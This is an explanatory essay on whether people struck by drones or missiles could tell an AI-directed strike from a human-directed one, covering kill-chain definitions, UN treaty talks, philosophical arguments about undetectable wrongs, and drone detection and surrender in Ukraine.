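# Autonomous weapons and whether a victim could tell an AI-directed strike from a human-directed one

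## What makes a strike AI-directed or human-directed

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons are older than artificial intelligence (AI), such as landmines and the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. AI has enabled autonomous weapons to look for more kinds of targets and travel farther to find them. Some armed forces also use AI before an attack, to draw up lists of people and buildings for an officer to approve as targets.

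Governments have argued for over a decade about whether autonomous weapons need separate rules, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. In September 2026, a group of government experts working under the treaty agreed by consensus on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. In November, a conference on the treaty did not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

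A person hit by a missile or drone usually cannot know whether a human or a computer selected them as a target. Some people conclude that the difference cannot matter, morally or legally, while others hold that it matters whether or not anyone can detect it. Both sides need to explain what the difference is. A strike is AI-directed if software made the final choice of what or whom to hit, and human-directed if a person made that choice, whether nearby or through a remote link. The term "final choice" is hard to apply because people or software make choices at several points in a modern strike.

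### The steps of a strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from noticing a target to checking the result of the attack. In a simple version, sensors gather data about an area and an analyst identifies what the data show. Someone selects one of the identified people or objects for attack. A commander approves the attack, a crew fires, and someone assesses what the weapon hit.

Software can take over part or all of any of these steps. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm in war, follows a fictional attack using technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for anything unusual and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks every phone that enters the site. One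 phone sends a text, a program translates it, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency protocol. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The system matches the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and a scoring program rates how likely he is to belong to the enemy force on a scale of one to ten. He gets a seven, the threshold for counting someone as a member.

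The analyst now has three minutes to review the evidence behind the seven: machine-translated social media posts, calls to known fighters, and camera sightings near a base. The analyst runs short of time, skips the rest, and confirms the rating. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Based on size and gait, the drone's software classifies four people loading trucks as military-aged males. The analyst recommends a strike.

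People approved each step in this case, so a strike that followed would be human-directed under the definition above. But nearly everything the analyst believed about Christo came from software, and there were only three minutes to disagree with it. Airwars invented the case to make a point, so it does not show how often this happens. It does illustrate how software with no role in the approval step can still determine most of what the approver believes.

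The last two steps, firing and assessment, raise fewer questions about who chose. Software may calculate the aim point or steer the weapon during firing, and may compare images from before and after the strike during assessment. Assessment matters more for later investigation because it produces part of the attacker's own record of the strike.

### Autonomous weapons, their neighbours and the loop

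*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2025) explains that a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then applies force when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or radar signals. The weapon's "choice" of target need be nothing more than this match. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike.

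None of this requires AI. A mine's target profile can be as simple as a weight on a plate. A mechanical mine contains no software, so its explosion is not an AI-directed strike. But the person who steps on it is in much the same position as someone an AI-directed drone has matched to a profile.

The ICRC also objects to describing machines as making decisions. It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and must judge whether the attack is lawful. Some strikes can still be called AI-directed, because the commander decides to attack but software selects the particular truck or person to hit.

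American policy uses nearly the same definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons more by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple missile may therefore count as autonomous when a very advanced one does not.

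Three other kinds of system resemble autonomous weapons. One is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, like the one in the Airwars story. The best-known real example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its definition of autonomous weapons, but its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists them as a serious concern, partly because people rely too heavily on their output. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the draft description then before the UN experts would not have covered them either.

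Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon in its last moments onto a target a person has already chosen. It is useful when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. The ICRC holds that "locking on" to such a target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

A remote operator can either fly an optionally autonomous weapon or switch it to choose targets itself. Knowing the type of weapon therefore helps very little in working out whether a human or an AI directed a given strike, unless you also know which mode the weapon was in.

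People often classify these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon can attack only targets that a person has chosen or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

This vocabulary is useful but can mislead. A supervisor "on the loop" can veto a strike, but declining to veto it is not the same as choosing the target. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons reflects this by including those that an operator supervises and can override, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have this kind of supervisor. Many people also mistake "human in the loop" for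 a US requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted in 2026 that people still use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as if they meant the same thing.

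### Five cases

When a soldier sees someone, takes them for an enemy and fires a rifle at them, the soldier does the sensing, selecting and firing. The bullet plays no part in choosing the target.

A remotely piloted strike is still human-directed, even when the soldier sits in a cabin a thousand miles away and watches through a drone's camera. The distance changes what the soldier and the person on the ground can see of each other.

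In the third case, the operator marks a truck on the screen, the radio link drops, and software flies the drone the rest of the way. This strike is also human-directed because a person chose the truck, but the software must keep identifying that truck from one frame to the next. If it slips onto a similar truck alongside in the last second, it seems right to call this a miss, like a bullet that drifts in the wind. That seems less right if the drone loses the truck behind a row of trees, searches for half a minute and settles on something that resembles it, because the software is then doing something close to selecting a target.

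In the fourth case, a computer produces a list of names and an officer approves them. The officer formally makes the final choice. Whether the officer really chose depends on details the formal approval does not record, such as how long the officer had, what evidence was on the screen apart from the computer's own output, and whether refusing was a real option. An officer who checks each name and rejects some is choosing, but one who approves every name in a few seconds is only signing off on the computer's choices. There is no agreed number of seconds or rate of refusals between these extremes at which a human-directed strike becomes an AI-directed one.

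The last case is a drone sent to search an area alone. A commander picks the valley, the hour and the type of target, such as tanks. The drone circles, finds a match and dives. This is an AI-directed strike, even though the commander settled a good deal beforehand. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), takes the same view. It does not exclude a weapon from the category of such systems just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

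Before the final text was adopted, the group's chair tried to define how much a commander must settle for the choice of targets to count as human. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, he distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the system determines what to hit. An order to strike "those six tanks" is a human choice, while an order to strike "any tank in the valley" leaves the choice to the machine. This distinction is sensible and holds up in most cases. But if there are only six tanks in the valley, both orders destroy the same tanks and differ only in what the commander knew when giving them, which no one inside a tank could observe.

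The text that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 covers weapons, together with technological components, that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The word "identifying" bears on the middle cases because each added function is another thing a system must be able to do to fit the description. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that states argued over the word in an earlier round of talks.

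The other key word in the UN text is "capable". The chair stressed that it refers to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The description therefore applies to weapons rather than to individual strikes. If an operator flies an optionally autonomous drone by hand into a bunker, the strike is human-directed, even though the drone may well be a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN text.

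Networks make the distinction even less clear. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that where many sensors, programs and launchers share data, the parts that spot, validate and fire on a target may change from one attack to the next. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it and concludes that one cannot always say in advance which combination is the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive, goes further and would treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system. On that view, the officer with the list looks more like a supervisor of an autonomous weapon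 than the user of an aid.

### Who could tell, and when

"Could the victim tell?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three, and the answers can differ for the same strike.

If the question is what a victim can perceive during the attack, the evidence is limited to what they see and hear. They may have a few minutes to observe the weapon, or no time at all. An optionally autonomous drone may look and sound the same in either mode.

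The question may instead be what an investigation could establish afterwards from wreckage, circuit boards, recorded radio signals, witnesses and the attacker's files. Debris can show what a drone was able to do, but it is harder to show which mode it was in when it hit. In the fourth case, where an officer approves a name on a computer's list, it is least clear who chose the target. The evidence is also hardest for victims to reach, because the bomb may carry no trace of the approval and the record of it is on the attacker's computers.

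The question can also be about a pattern of strikes. One strike may reveal nothing, but several hundred might show a pace that no human staff could keep up, the same mistake repeated, or attacks that stay accurate when jamming has cut every radio link. Such evidence supports a claim about a campaign, but it is much weaker evidence of what chose the target in any one strike.

Whether a victim could tell also depends on which victim is meant. The term covers the dead, survivors, relatives, and people who live under the threat of attack but are never hit. It includes soldiers as well as civilians, whether or not the attack was lawful. The dead knew at most what they could perceive at the time, and many perceived nothing. Survivors can compare their memories with what investigators find. Relatives were often elsewhere and have no impressions of the attack, but they have years in which to ask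 questions, and may eventually learn things about the death that the person who died could not have known. People living under drones witness many strikes, or hear about them from neighbours, and form beliefs about what is overhead. They use these beliefs, some of them mistaken, to decide whether to go to market or send their children to school.

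## The argument that a difference nobody can detect does not matter

The reasoning from "nobody under attack can tell" to "it does not matter" is the no-difference argument. People usually state it in one breath, but it depends on four premises:

1. Those attacked cannot tell who or what chose the target.
2. What they cannot tell makes no difference to them.
3. What makes no difference to them makes no moral difference.
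4. The law should not rest on differences that outsiders cannot see.

Premises 1 to 3 together support the moral conclusion that an AI-directed strike is no worse than an otherwise identical human-directed one. Premise 4 supports the legal conclusion that treaties and courts should ignore the difference. Someone can accept premise 4 while rejecting premises 2 and 3. For example, a diplomat might think it monstrous to let software choose whom to kill, and still think a ban pointless because nobody could catch a government breaking it. "Outsiders" also covers more people than "those attacked", including investigators, judges and other governments, who may be able to find out what the person attacked could not.

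### Baker's essay on invisible violations

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, wrote about undetectable choices of target in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge in December 2018. He begins with an ICRC report that sorts objections to these weapons into two types. The first type concerns the limits of the technology, such as whether a weapon can follow the law. Baker regards these objections as contingent, because machines may improve and because a weapon that would be unreliable in a crowded city might do well protecting a ship from incoming aircraft. Objections of the second type would hold however good the machines became. He concentrates on one of these, the dignity objection, which is the claim that killing someone on a machine's decision wrongs that person, however accurate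 the machine.

Baker doubts that anyone has convincingly explained how an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the people it kills, but he grants for the sake of argument that it does. He predicts that armed forces will generally prefer optionally autonomous weapons. An outside observer will find it difficult or impossible to tell whether such a weapon is in autonomous mode. So when one kills someone, everyone except whoever decides how to set the switch can say only that the person's dignity "might have been violated, but we just do not know".

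Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation. A peeping Tom who is never caught has still violated his victim's right to privacy. Baker therefore does not dismiss the difference, but he argues that if the invisible violations are potentially the most common ones, they make an "uncomfortably ethereal basis" for regulating anything as crude as violence in war. In his view, the laws and ethics of war aim almost exclusively to reduce physical harm and suffering. He adds, following the just-war scholar Valerie Morkevičius, that governments are more likely to obey rules that reflect how they actually fight. People who want to go beyond such rules should at least realise how unusual that step is.

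Of the four premises, Baker accepts the first for one kind of weapon, rejects the third, and holds a mild version of the fourth. It is a mistake to cite him for the view that an undetectable difference cannot matter, because his concession about the peeping Tom contradicts it.

He starts from a forecast that he considers likely but has not demonstrated from what armies buy. If armies bought many weapons without remote control, the observer's problem would be much smaller, because identifying the weapon would help greatly in working out whether a human or an AI chose the target.

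### "When you are dead, you are dead"

A blunter, similar-sounding objection is that it makes no difference whether a machine or a human kills you, because "when you are dead, you are dead". In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which argues for a ban on grounds of dignity, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer raise this objection, one of three to their own proposal, in order to reject it. The law professor Perišić quotes the line in *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025) with only a citation to their article, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for Rosert and Sauer's opinion.

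The remark relies entirely on the outcome, which is the same for the victim whether an AI or a human directs the strike. It would apply just as well if victims could tell the difference, for example because every drone carried a lamp showing which was in control.

Taken literally, the remark proves too much, because it implies that two deaths are morally the same if they are the same for the people who die. By that reasoning, a man's death is no worse if his brother smothers him in his sleep than if his heart stops. Soldiers who shoot a prisoner after he has surrendered commit a war crime, even though he would be just as dead if they had shot him during the battle.

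Perišić suggests a more sensible reading of the remark. She treats it as consequentialist, meaning that it judges acts by their results, and adds the condition that the person killed is a legitimate target and the attack satisfies international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. This version does not excuse murder, but only because it fixes in advance what can make a killing in war wrong. It assumes that who or what made the decision to kill cannot make it wrong, which is the point in dispute.

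Rosert and Sauer give two replies. The first is that a death no human meaningfully decided on is arbitrary for the person dying, and that a weapon that kills by algorithm reduces its victim to a data point. This repeats the dignity objection and will not persuade anyone who doubts it. The second, which they consider more important, is that a society risks losing touch with basic humanitarian norms if none of its soldiers carries the burden of having killed. They do not measure this risk, but it does not depend on what the victim can perceive, so it would be a moral difference even if premises 1 and 2 were both true.

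They also respond to Baker's charge of awkwardness, which they take to be mainly that "dignity" is vague. They point out that lawyers already work with vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is a fair answer about vagueness, but it doesn't address his point about invisible violations.

### Wrongs that nobody feels

Premise 2 is close to the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. In *Death*, the philosopher Nagel (1970) points out that the saying implies nothing bad has happened to a man whose friends betray him, laugh at him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face, as long as he never finds out and never suffers for it. Nagel disagrees. He thinks the man would be unhappy to discover the betrayal because betrayal is bad, not that betrayal is bad merely because discovering it would make him unhappy.

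Nagel's other main example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wishes, and he does not mind his condition. Most people would still call this a terrible misfortune for him as well as for his family. That judgement depends on the contrast between his present life and the one he would have had, not on how he feels now. Nagel concludes that some good and bad fortune consists in relations between a person and circumstances that may lie outside their awareness or even their lifetime. This is why he thinks breaking a deathbed promise injures the person who died.

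In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. While your body floated in a tank, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not only feel as if they are doing them. If he is right, a difference that a person inside the machine could not detect still matters a great deal to how well their life goes.

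These examples are good evidence against premise 2 as a general rule, but weaker evidence against applying it to missiles. In each example, the person fails to notice the loss of something that people plainly value: real friends, an adult mind, actual achievements. Extending the examples to an AI-directed strike would require showing that people have a comparable stake in who or what decides to kill them. Some soldiers might care about this very much, while others might prefer whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes.

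The philosopher Arthur Ripstein's best-known example counts against premise 3 instead. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your house, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You never find out, and your life goes no worse. Unlike the man with false friends, you have lost nothing you valued. Yet the stranger has wronged you, because you have the right to decide who uses your home. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein uses wrongs of this sort to argue against John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", based on each person's independence from other people's choices.

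Courts have long treated harmless trespass in the same way. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man walked onto someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court disagreed and held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the damage affects only how much the trespasser owes. Ripstein explains in *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* that courts can award "nominal damages", a token sum that recognises that a wrong took place. English law likewise defines battery as unauthorised touching, whether or not it injures anyone.

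A stranger who naps undetected in someone's house violates the homeowner's right that strangers stay out. But a soldier in a war has no legal right that the enemy refrain from killing him, so if an autonomous weapon violates any right of his, it must be a narrower one, such as a right that a person make the decision.

Rights as narrow as that exist elsewhere. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation by one surgeon, but a colleague of equal skill performs it while she is under anaesthetic, with the same result, and nobody ever tells her. Many people would think the two surgeons had wronged her. The example shows that a wrong can consist entirely in who did something. But the patient had agreed to a particular surgeon, while people under attack have made no such agreement, so it would take a separate argument to show that killing in war can involve this kind of wrong.

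Not everyone accepts even Baker's peeping Tom example. Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. He still wants severe punishment for voyeurs whose watching is discovered, because the harm can then be grave, and he admits that the intuition that undiscovered watching is wrong is hard to shake. Someone who follows Doyle can keep premise 3 despite Ripstein's example, but will probably have to say that the stranger in the bed did nothing wrong either.

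### The case for counting only what people experience

Premise 2 has a serious defence, and many people find it natural. Pomona College's *Death Notes for December 1*, a teacher's record of a class on Nagel, reports that most of the students disagreed with him and thought that something cannot be bad for you if you do not experience it. They thought friends who only pretend to like you, but never let it show, are pretty much as good for you as real ones.

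A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. If events that never reach someone could change it, a woman's life might get worse because of a rumour among people she will never meet. It is hard to see what "worse for her" would mean in that case.

People who hold this view can also explain why Nagel's examples seem so persuasive. In ordinary life, betrayals tend to be discovered and false friends tend to behave differently when we need them, so we have good reason to hate betrayal. We still hate it when a philosopher stipulates that it will never have any effects. Defenders of the view can reverse Nozick's example too. Suppose someone tells you that you have spent your whole life in his machine, and offers to unplug you. If you would hesitate, perhaps people who refuse to enter the machine are attached to the life they already have, rather than to reality for its own sake.

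The view need not imply that death is harmless, although some philosophers accept that conclusion. David Suits replied to Nagel in "Why Death is Not Bad for the One Who Died", which *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) ranks among the most important discussions of the subject. A more moderate version counts the experiences people miss as well as those they have. On this version, someone who dies painlessly at thirty loses decades of good experiences. That loss explains why murdering someone in their sleep is terrible, without appealing to harms the victim never feels.

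Suppose two soldiers die at the same instant, from identical missiles, with no warning. An officer chose one and software chose the other. Their lives had felt the same until then, and each would otherwise have had the same years ahead. On the moderate view, neither fared worse. Premise 2 is most plausible in this case, because an opponent has to claim that the soldier chosen by software suffered an extra harm that made no difference to anything he felt or would have felt.

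That defence covers only strikes that match in all their effects, which is much less than premise 2 claims. People can be affected by something they cannot detect. A family may have no way of knowing that there is lead in its water, but the lead can still seriously harm the children. Similarly, if software and human officers mistake farmers for fighters at different rates, farmers are better off under whichever makes the mistake less often, even if they cannot tell which is choosing the targets. So premise 2 is false as it stands. It should say that what people cannot detect makes no difference to them if everything they go through is also the same. Whether real AI-directed and human-directed strikes meet that condition is a factual question.

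The defence also applies only to people who never find out and never wonder. Survivors and relatives may learn what chose the target, and mind very much. If a woman living under drones is terrified because she thinks a machine is hunting her, her fear is just as real when a human operator is at the controls. On a view that counts only experience, people's beliefs about what chose the target matter directly, while the truth matters only through its effects. An uncomfortable consequence of this view is that an attacker could improve matters by lying convincingly about what was choosing the targets, because the lie would remove the distress caused by believing it was a machine.

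Even where the defence succeeds, it is a theory about welfare, not about right and wrong. Premise 3 also requires two assumptions, that morality depends on welfare alone and that only the welfare of the people attacked counts. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, accept the first assumption. They would reject the second because they count everyone's welfare, including that of the operators, the bereaved, and people who may die in later wars if these weapons make wars easier to start.

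### Rules about facts that outsiders cannot see

Premise 4 is wrong as a description of existing law. *To See and Be Seen* (2018), a law article, illustrates this with the legend of Lady Godiva, who rode naked through Coventry. Her guilt is doubtful under indecent exposure statutes that require an intention to arouse or alarm, but the case against her is quite strong under statutes that don't. Bystanders would see the same ride whatever she intended. Much of the criminal law, including the law of war crimes, depends on intentions that nobody can observe and courts have to infer.

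However, lawmakers do sometimes deliberately avoid making the law depend on hidden facts, and this is the best evidence for premise 4. In the leading English case on carelessness, which Ripstein describes, a farmer's haystack was in danger of catching fire by itself. His attempt to reduce the risk made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because it compared his conduct with that of a reasonable person, not with his own capacities. The English judge Patrick Devlin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* discusses, thought that lawmakers who turn a moral idea into a crime must trim it until its limits are clear enough for a court to convict or acquit.

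Devlin treated practical difficulties as factors to weigh against the case for a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that the fact that conduct will continue whether or not it is a crime cannot be a conclusive objection to a law, since that would rule out laws against murder and theft. The same reasoning supports a moderate version of premise 4, in which the case for a rule has to be stronger the harder a breach is to detect. Baker's word "awkward" fits this version well.

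The position of the switch that sets a weapon's mode is in one way easier to establish than an intention, because a machine can record it and a crew member can testify to it. In another way it is harder, because the record and the crew both belong to the attacker. Bribery is also hard to detect, since both parties want to hide it and its victims seldom know that it took place. Lawmakers have kept it illegal and required companies to keep honest accounts. A treaty could likewise require governments to record and disclose each weapon's mode, although governments at war are far less willing than companies to open their files.

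Diplomats can also avoid the problem by regulating weapons instead of strikes. The UN experts' description already suits this approach because it is based on what a system can do. A ban on owning the systems it covers would not require anyone to know which mode a weapon was in during a particular strike. But it would also ban optionally autonomous weapons that their owners only ever flew by hand, and governments that value the option would resist it.

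Baker's account of the law of war also omits an important crime, "outrages upon personal dignity". Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for every armed conflict, prohibits such outrages, and the International Criminal Court can try people for them. Britain reproduces the court's definition in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* (2001). According to a note to the definition, the victim "need not personally be aware" of the humiliation, and victims can include dead people.

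Gureghian Hall (2025), in *The war crime of outrages against the personal dignity of the dead*, traces this wording to discussion papers from August 1999 and finds no recorded disagreement over it. National courts have since applied it in cases where the victims were dead and could not have felt anything. In 2016 a German court convicted a militant who had posed with the severed heads of two Syrian soldiers, and a Finnish court convicted an Iraqi sergeant who had posted on Facebook a photograph of himself with a severed head.

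These convictions are more settled than the theory behind them. Gureghian Hall acknowledges that most scholars think the dead have no interests whose violation could justify punishing someone. He favours the view that such treatment wrongs the person who was once alive and would have objected strongly to it. This is close to Nagel's account of the deathbed promise.

This crime is a clear exception to the idea that the law of war ignores what victims cannot perceive, but it does not extend easily to drone strikes. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, quotes an International Criminal Court decision that limits the crime to victims who are "in the hands of" the perpetrator's side. A person hit by a missile fired from many miles away is not in the hands of the side that fired it. The dead soldiers also could not see what the militant did to them, but everyone who looked at his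 photographs could. These cases therefore do not answer Baker's worry, which concerns a violation that only the attacker can see.

### What evidence can settle

Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and evidence can decide it, weapon by weapon and observer by observer.

Evidence can also settle much of premise 2 once its extra condition is added. The premise then depends on whether software and people hit different targets, whether someone on the ground can surrender to one but not the other, and whether believing that a machine is choosing makes life under drones harder to bear. If the answer to all three were no, the only remaining dispute would be about the two soldiers who died in the same instant, which no measurement could settle.

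Premise 3 is a moral claim. The cases of the peeping Tom and the stranger in the bed give strong reasons to reject it as a general rule, though rejecting it does not show that software wrongs the people it selects as targets. Surveys can measure how many people feel that it does, and public opinion may affect the prospects of a treaty, but a majority can be mistaken about a moral question.

The moderate form of premise 4 depends on how reliably an outsider could establish whether a person or an AI chose the target, and on what it would take to make an attacker hand over the records.

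## What a person under attack can perceive, and whether they can surrender or plead

Premise 1 of the no-difference argument is that those attacked cannot tell who or what chose the target. Many cannot even tell that a weapon is coming. An aircraft several miles up may be too small to see and too faint to hear, and a missile that flies faster than sound arrives before its noise. A person killed this way has no evidence of whether an officer or a program chose them.

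Small drones give more warning because they fly low and often linger. Human Rights Watch's *Listen, Run, Hide* describes how people in the Ukrainian city of Kherson listen for Russian quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that can carry explosives. Volodymyr, who distributes aid, listens for fifteen minutes before he leaves home. On the road he speeds across open ground, then brakes under clumps of trees to listen again. Olha stays in her garage until a neighbour tells her the sky is clear. Listening does not always work. When Viktoria, an ambulance medical assistant, went out at night to people a drone had injured, the engine, shouting and barking dogs made it hard to hear the next drone until it was close.

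Some larger drones may be getting quieter. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, has assessed that some of Ukraine's acoustic sensors may miss Russian jet drones on their final approach. People on the ground may well not hear them either.

Even from a clear sound, a person can tell at most the type of aircraft, not who is choosing the target. The way a drone flies is only slightly more informative. In August 2024 a drone followed a Kherson grocer's van for a minute before dropping a munition directly above the driver's seat. Human Rights Watch says a person was behind the pursuit, but tracking software can also keep a camera centered on a moving van, and a drone searching for its own target would also have to circle and hover.

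### Listening for radio signals

Radio signals are better evidence of who is in control. The operator of an ordinary drone sends it commands, and the drone sends back video. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up some of this traffic. Mezha's *Pocket Radio Intelligence* explains how Ukrainian soldiers' pocket-sized detectors do this. One of the first, the Tsukorok, beeps when it detects a signal on the frequencies that operators use for control. It picks up reconnaissance aircraft, which transmit on those frequencies, from up to 500 metres away. It generally misses first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, because they only receive on those frequencies.

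Newer detectors pick up the drone's video feed instead. One of them, the Chuika 3.0, displays the picture that the enemy pilot is watching. *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (Hubina, 2025) lists it among the most popular products on a Ukrainian military marketplace. An instructor told Mezha that his unit had used one to detect a drone two to three kilometres away. If a drone encrypts its video, a detector may register the drone but cannot show the picture.

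A person whose drone detector shows intercepted video can see what the pilot sees. In *Will a drone detector save you*, the photographer Viacheslav Ratynskyi describes stopping on a highway in eastern Ukraine to take a photograph. When he and his colleague got back in the car, their detector showed the same highway as seen by a Russian drone that was looking for a target.

Live video from a drone is probably the strongest evidence of human involvement that someone under it can get without any response from it, but it does not prove that a person is choosing the target. The video shows that the drone is transmitting and suggests that somebody is watching, but that person might be steering or supervising software that picks the targets. The video can also continue after the operator has lost control, since jamming may block commands to the drone without stopping its video transmission.

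Detectors also miss many drones. In the town of Kostiantynivka in December 2025, Ratynskyi and his companions ran for cover under dozens of drones while their detector showed a single image, from a drone over a field elsewhere. He admits that its sound was off and that they may have missed other images. Operators keep changing frequencies, so older detectors become what he calls good luck charms.

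### Why silence proves little

A drone that guides itself to a target need not transmit anything, so these detectors cannot find it. Investigators who examined drones that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026 found no antennas for communicating with an operator. A soldier who sees a drone while the detector stays quiet might therefore infer that software is controlling it.

In Ukraine it would usually be a mistake to conclude that a drone with no radio signal has no pilot, because many such drones are flown by people through fibre-optic cable. The drone unreels the cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or intercept. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. According to Ukrinform's *Kherson RMA*, the head of the Kherson region put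 their share among Russian drones there at between 10 and 50%, depending on the area. As Ratynskyi's car was leaving Kostiantynivka, it passed a fibre-optic drone waiting at the roadside for a vehicle. The drone took off after the car, which escaped by driving at over 160 kilometres an hour. The people inside would have found it very hard to tell this drone from one that selects its own targets.

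A drone may also be radio-silent because somebody chose its destination before launch. Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored map images, as Murdoch (2026) explains in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Nobody needs to be in contact with the drone during the flight, but the strike is human-directed if a planner picked the building it hits.

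Terminal guidance also makes it harder for a victim to tell whether a human directed the strike. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes Ukraine's growing use of it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that until recently neither side had used machine vision on a large scale for anything other than terminal guidance. If a drone flies steadily at someone through heavy jamming, software is therefore probably steering it, but a person probably still chose the target.

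A detected signal can also mislead. Fibre-optic drones typically rely on scout drones that do transmit, according to *Eyes and Ears on the Battlefield*, a newsletter from Mriya Aid, a charity that supplies detectors. So a detector may pick up a scout while a silent drone makes the attack. If the silent drone were choosing its own targets, the signal would wrongly suggest that a person had chosen them.

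### Signalling to a weapon

A person who learns nothing by watching and listening may still try to get a reaction by stopping, raising their hands or waving something white. If the weapon turns away, that seems to show that someone understood the gesture, while if it keeps coming, that may suggest no human is operating it.

The second inference is unsafe. On 3 November 2025 a Russian FPV drone killed two civilians and their dog on a road near the village of Kruhliakivka, in Kharkiv region. Prosecutors quoted by the Kyiv Independent (2025) say the victims were carrying a white flag, and have opened a war-crimes investigation. A Ukrainian brigade claims in Ukrainska Pravda's *Two civilians walking with white flag and dog killed* (2025) that Russian forces struck the civilians deliberately and filmed the attack for propaganda. If so, the flag failed because the people who saw it chose to ignore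 it.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), examines whether a machine could respond properly to surrender. The law forbids attacking someone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Sparrow grants that autonomous weapons may become good at telling military targets from civilian ones, at least in some settings. He thinks surrender is harder to detect than a soldier, because the weapon must recognise what the soldier is doing and what he means by it, as well as recognising an object.

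A tank crew typically surrenders by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and climbing out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. In Sparrow's analysis, people who surrender, however they signal it, intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable.

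People who signal surrender may be pretending. If a weapon stops attacking whenever someone raises their hands, enemy soldiers can raise theirs each time it appears and go back to fighting when it leaves. If its designers make it harder to fool, it will kill people who are really surrendering. Human soldiers face the same problem, but Sparrow thinks they are far better at reading one another's intentions. He adds that an autonomous weapon probably cannot take prisoners. A soldier who surrenders to one with no troops nearby might be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Armies that know this may come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

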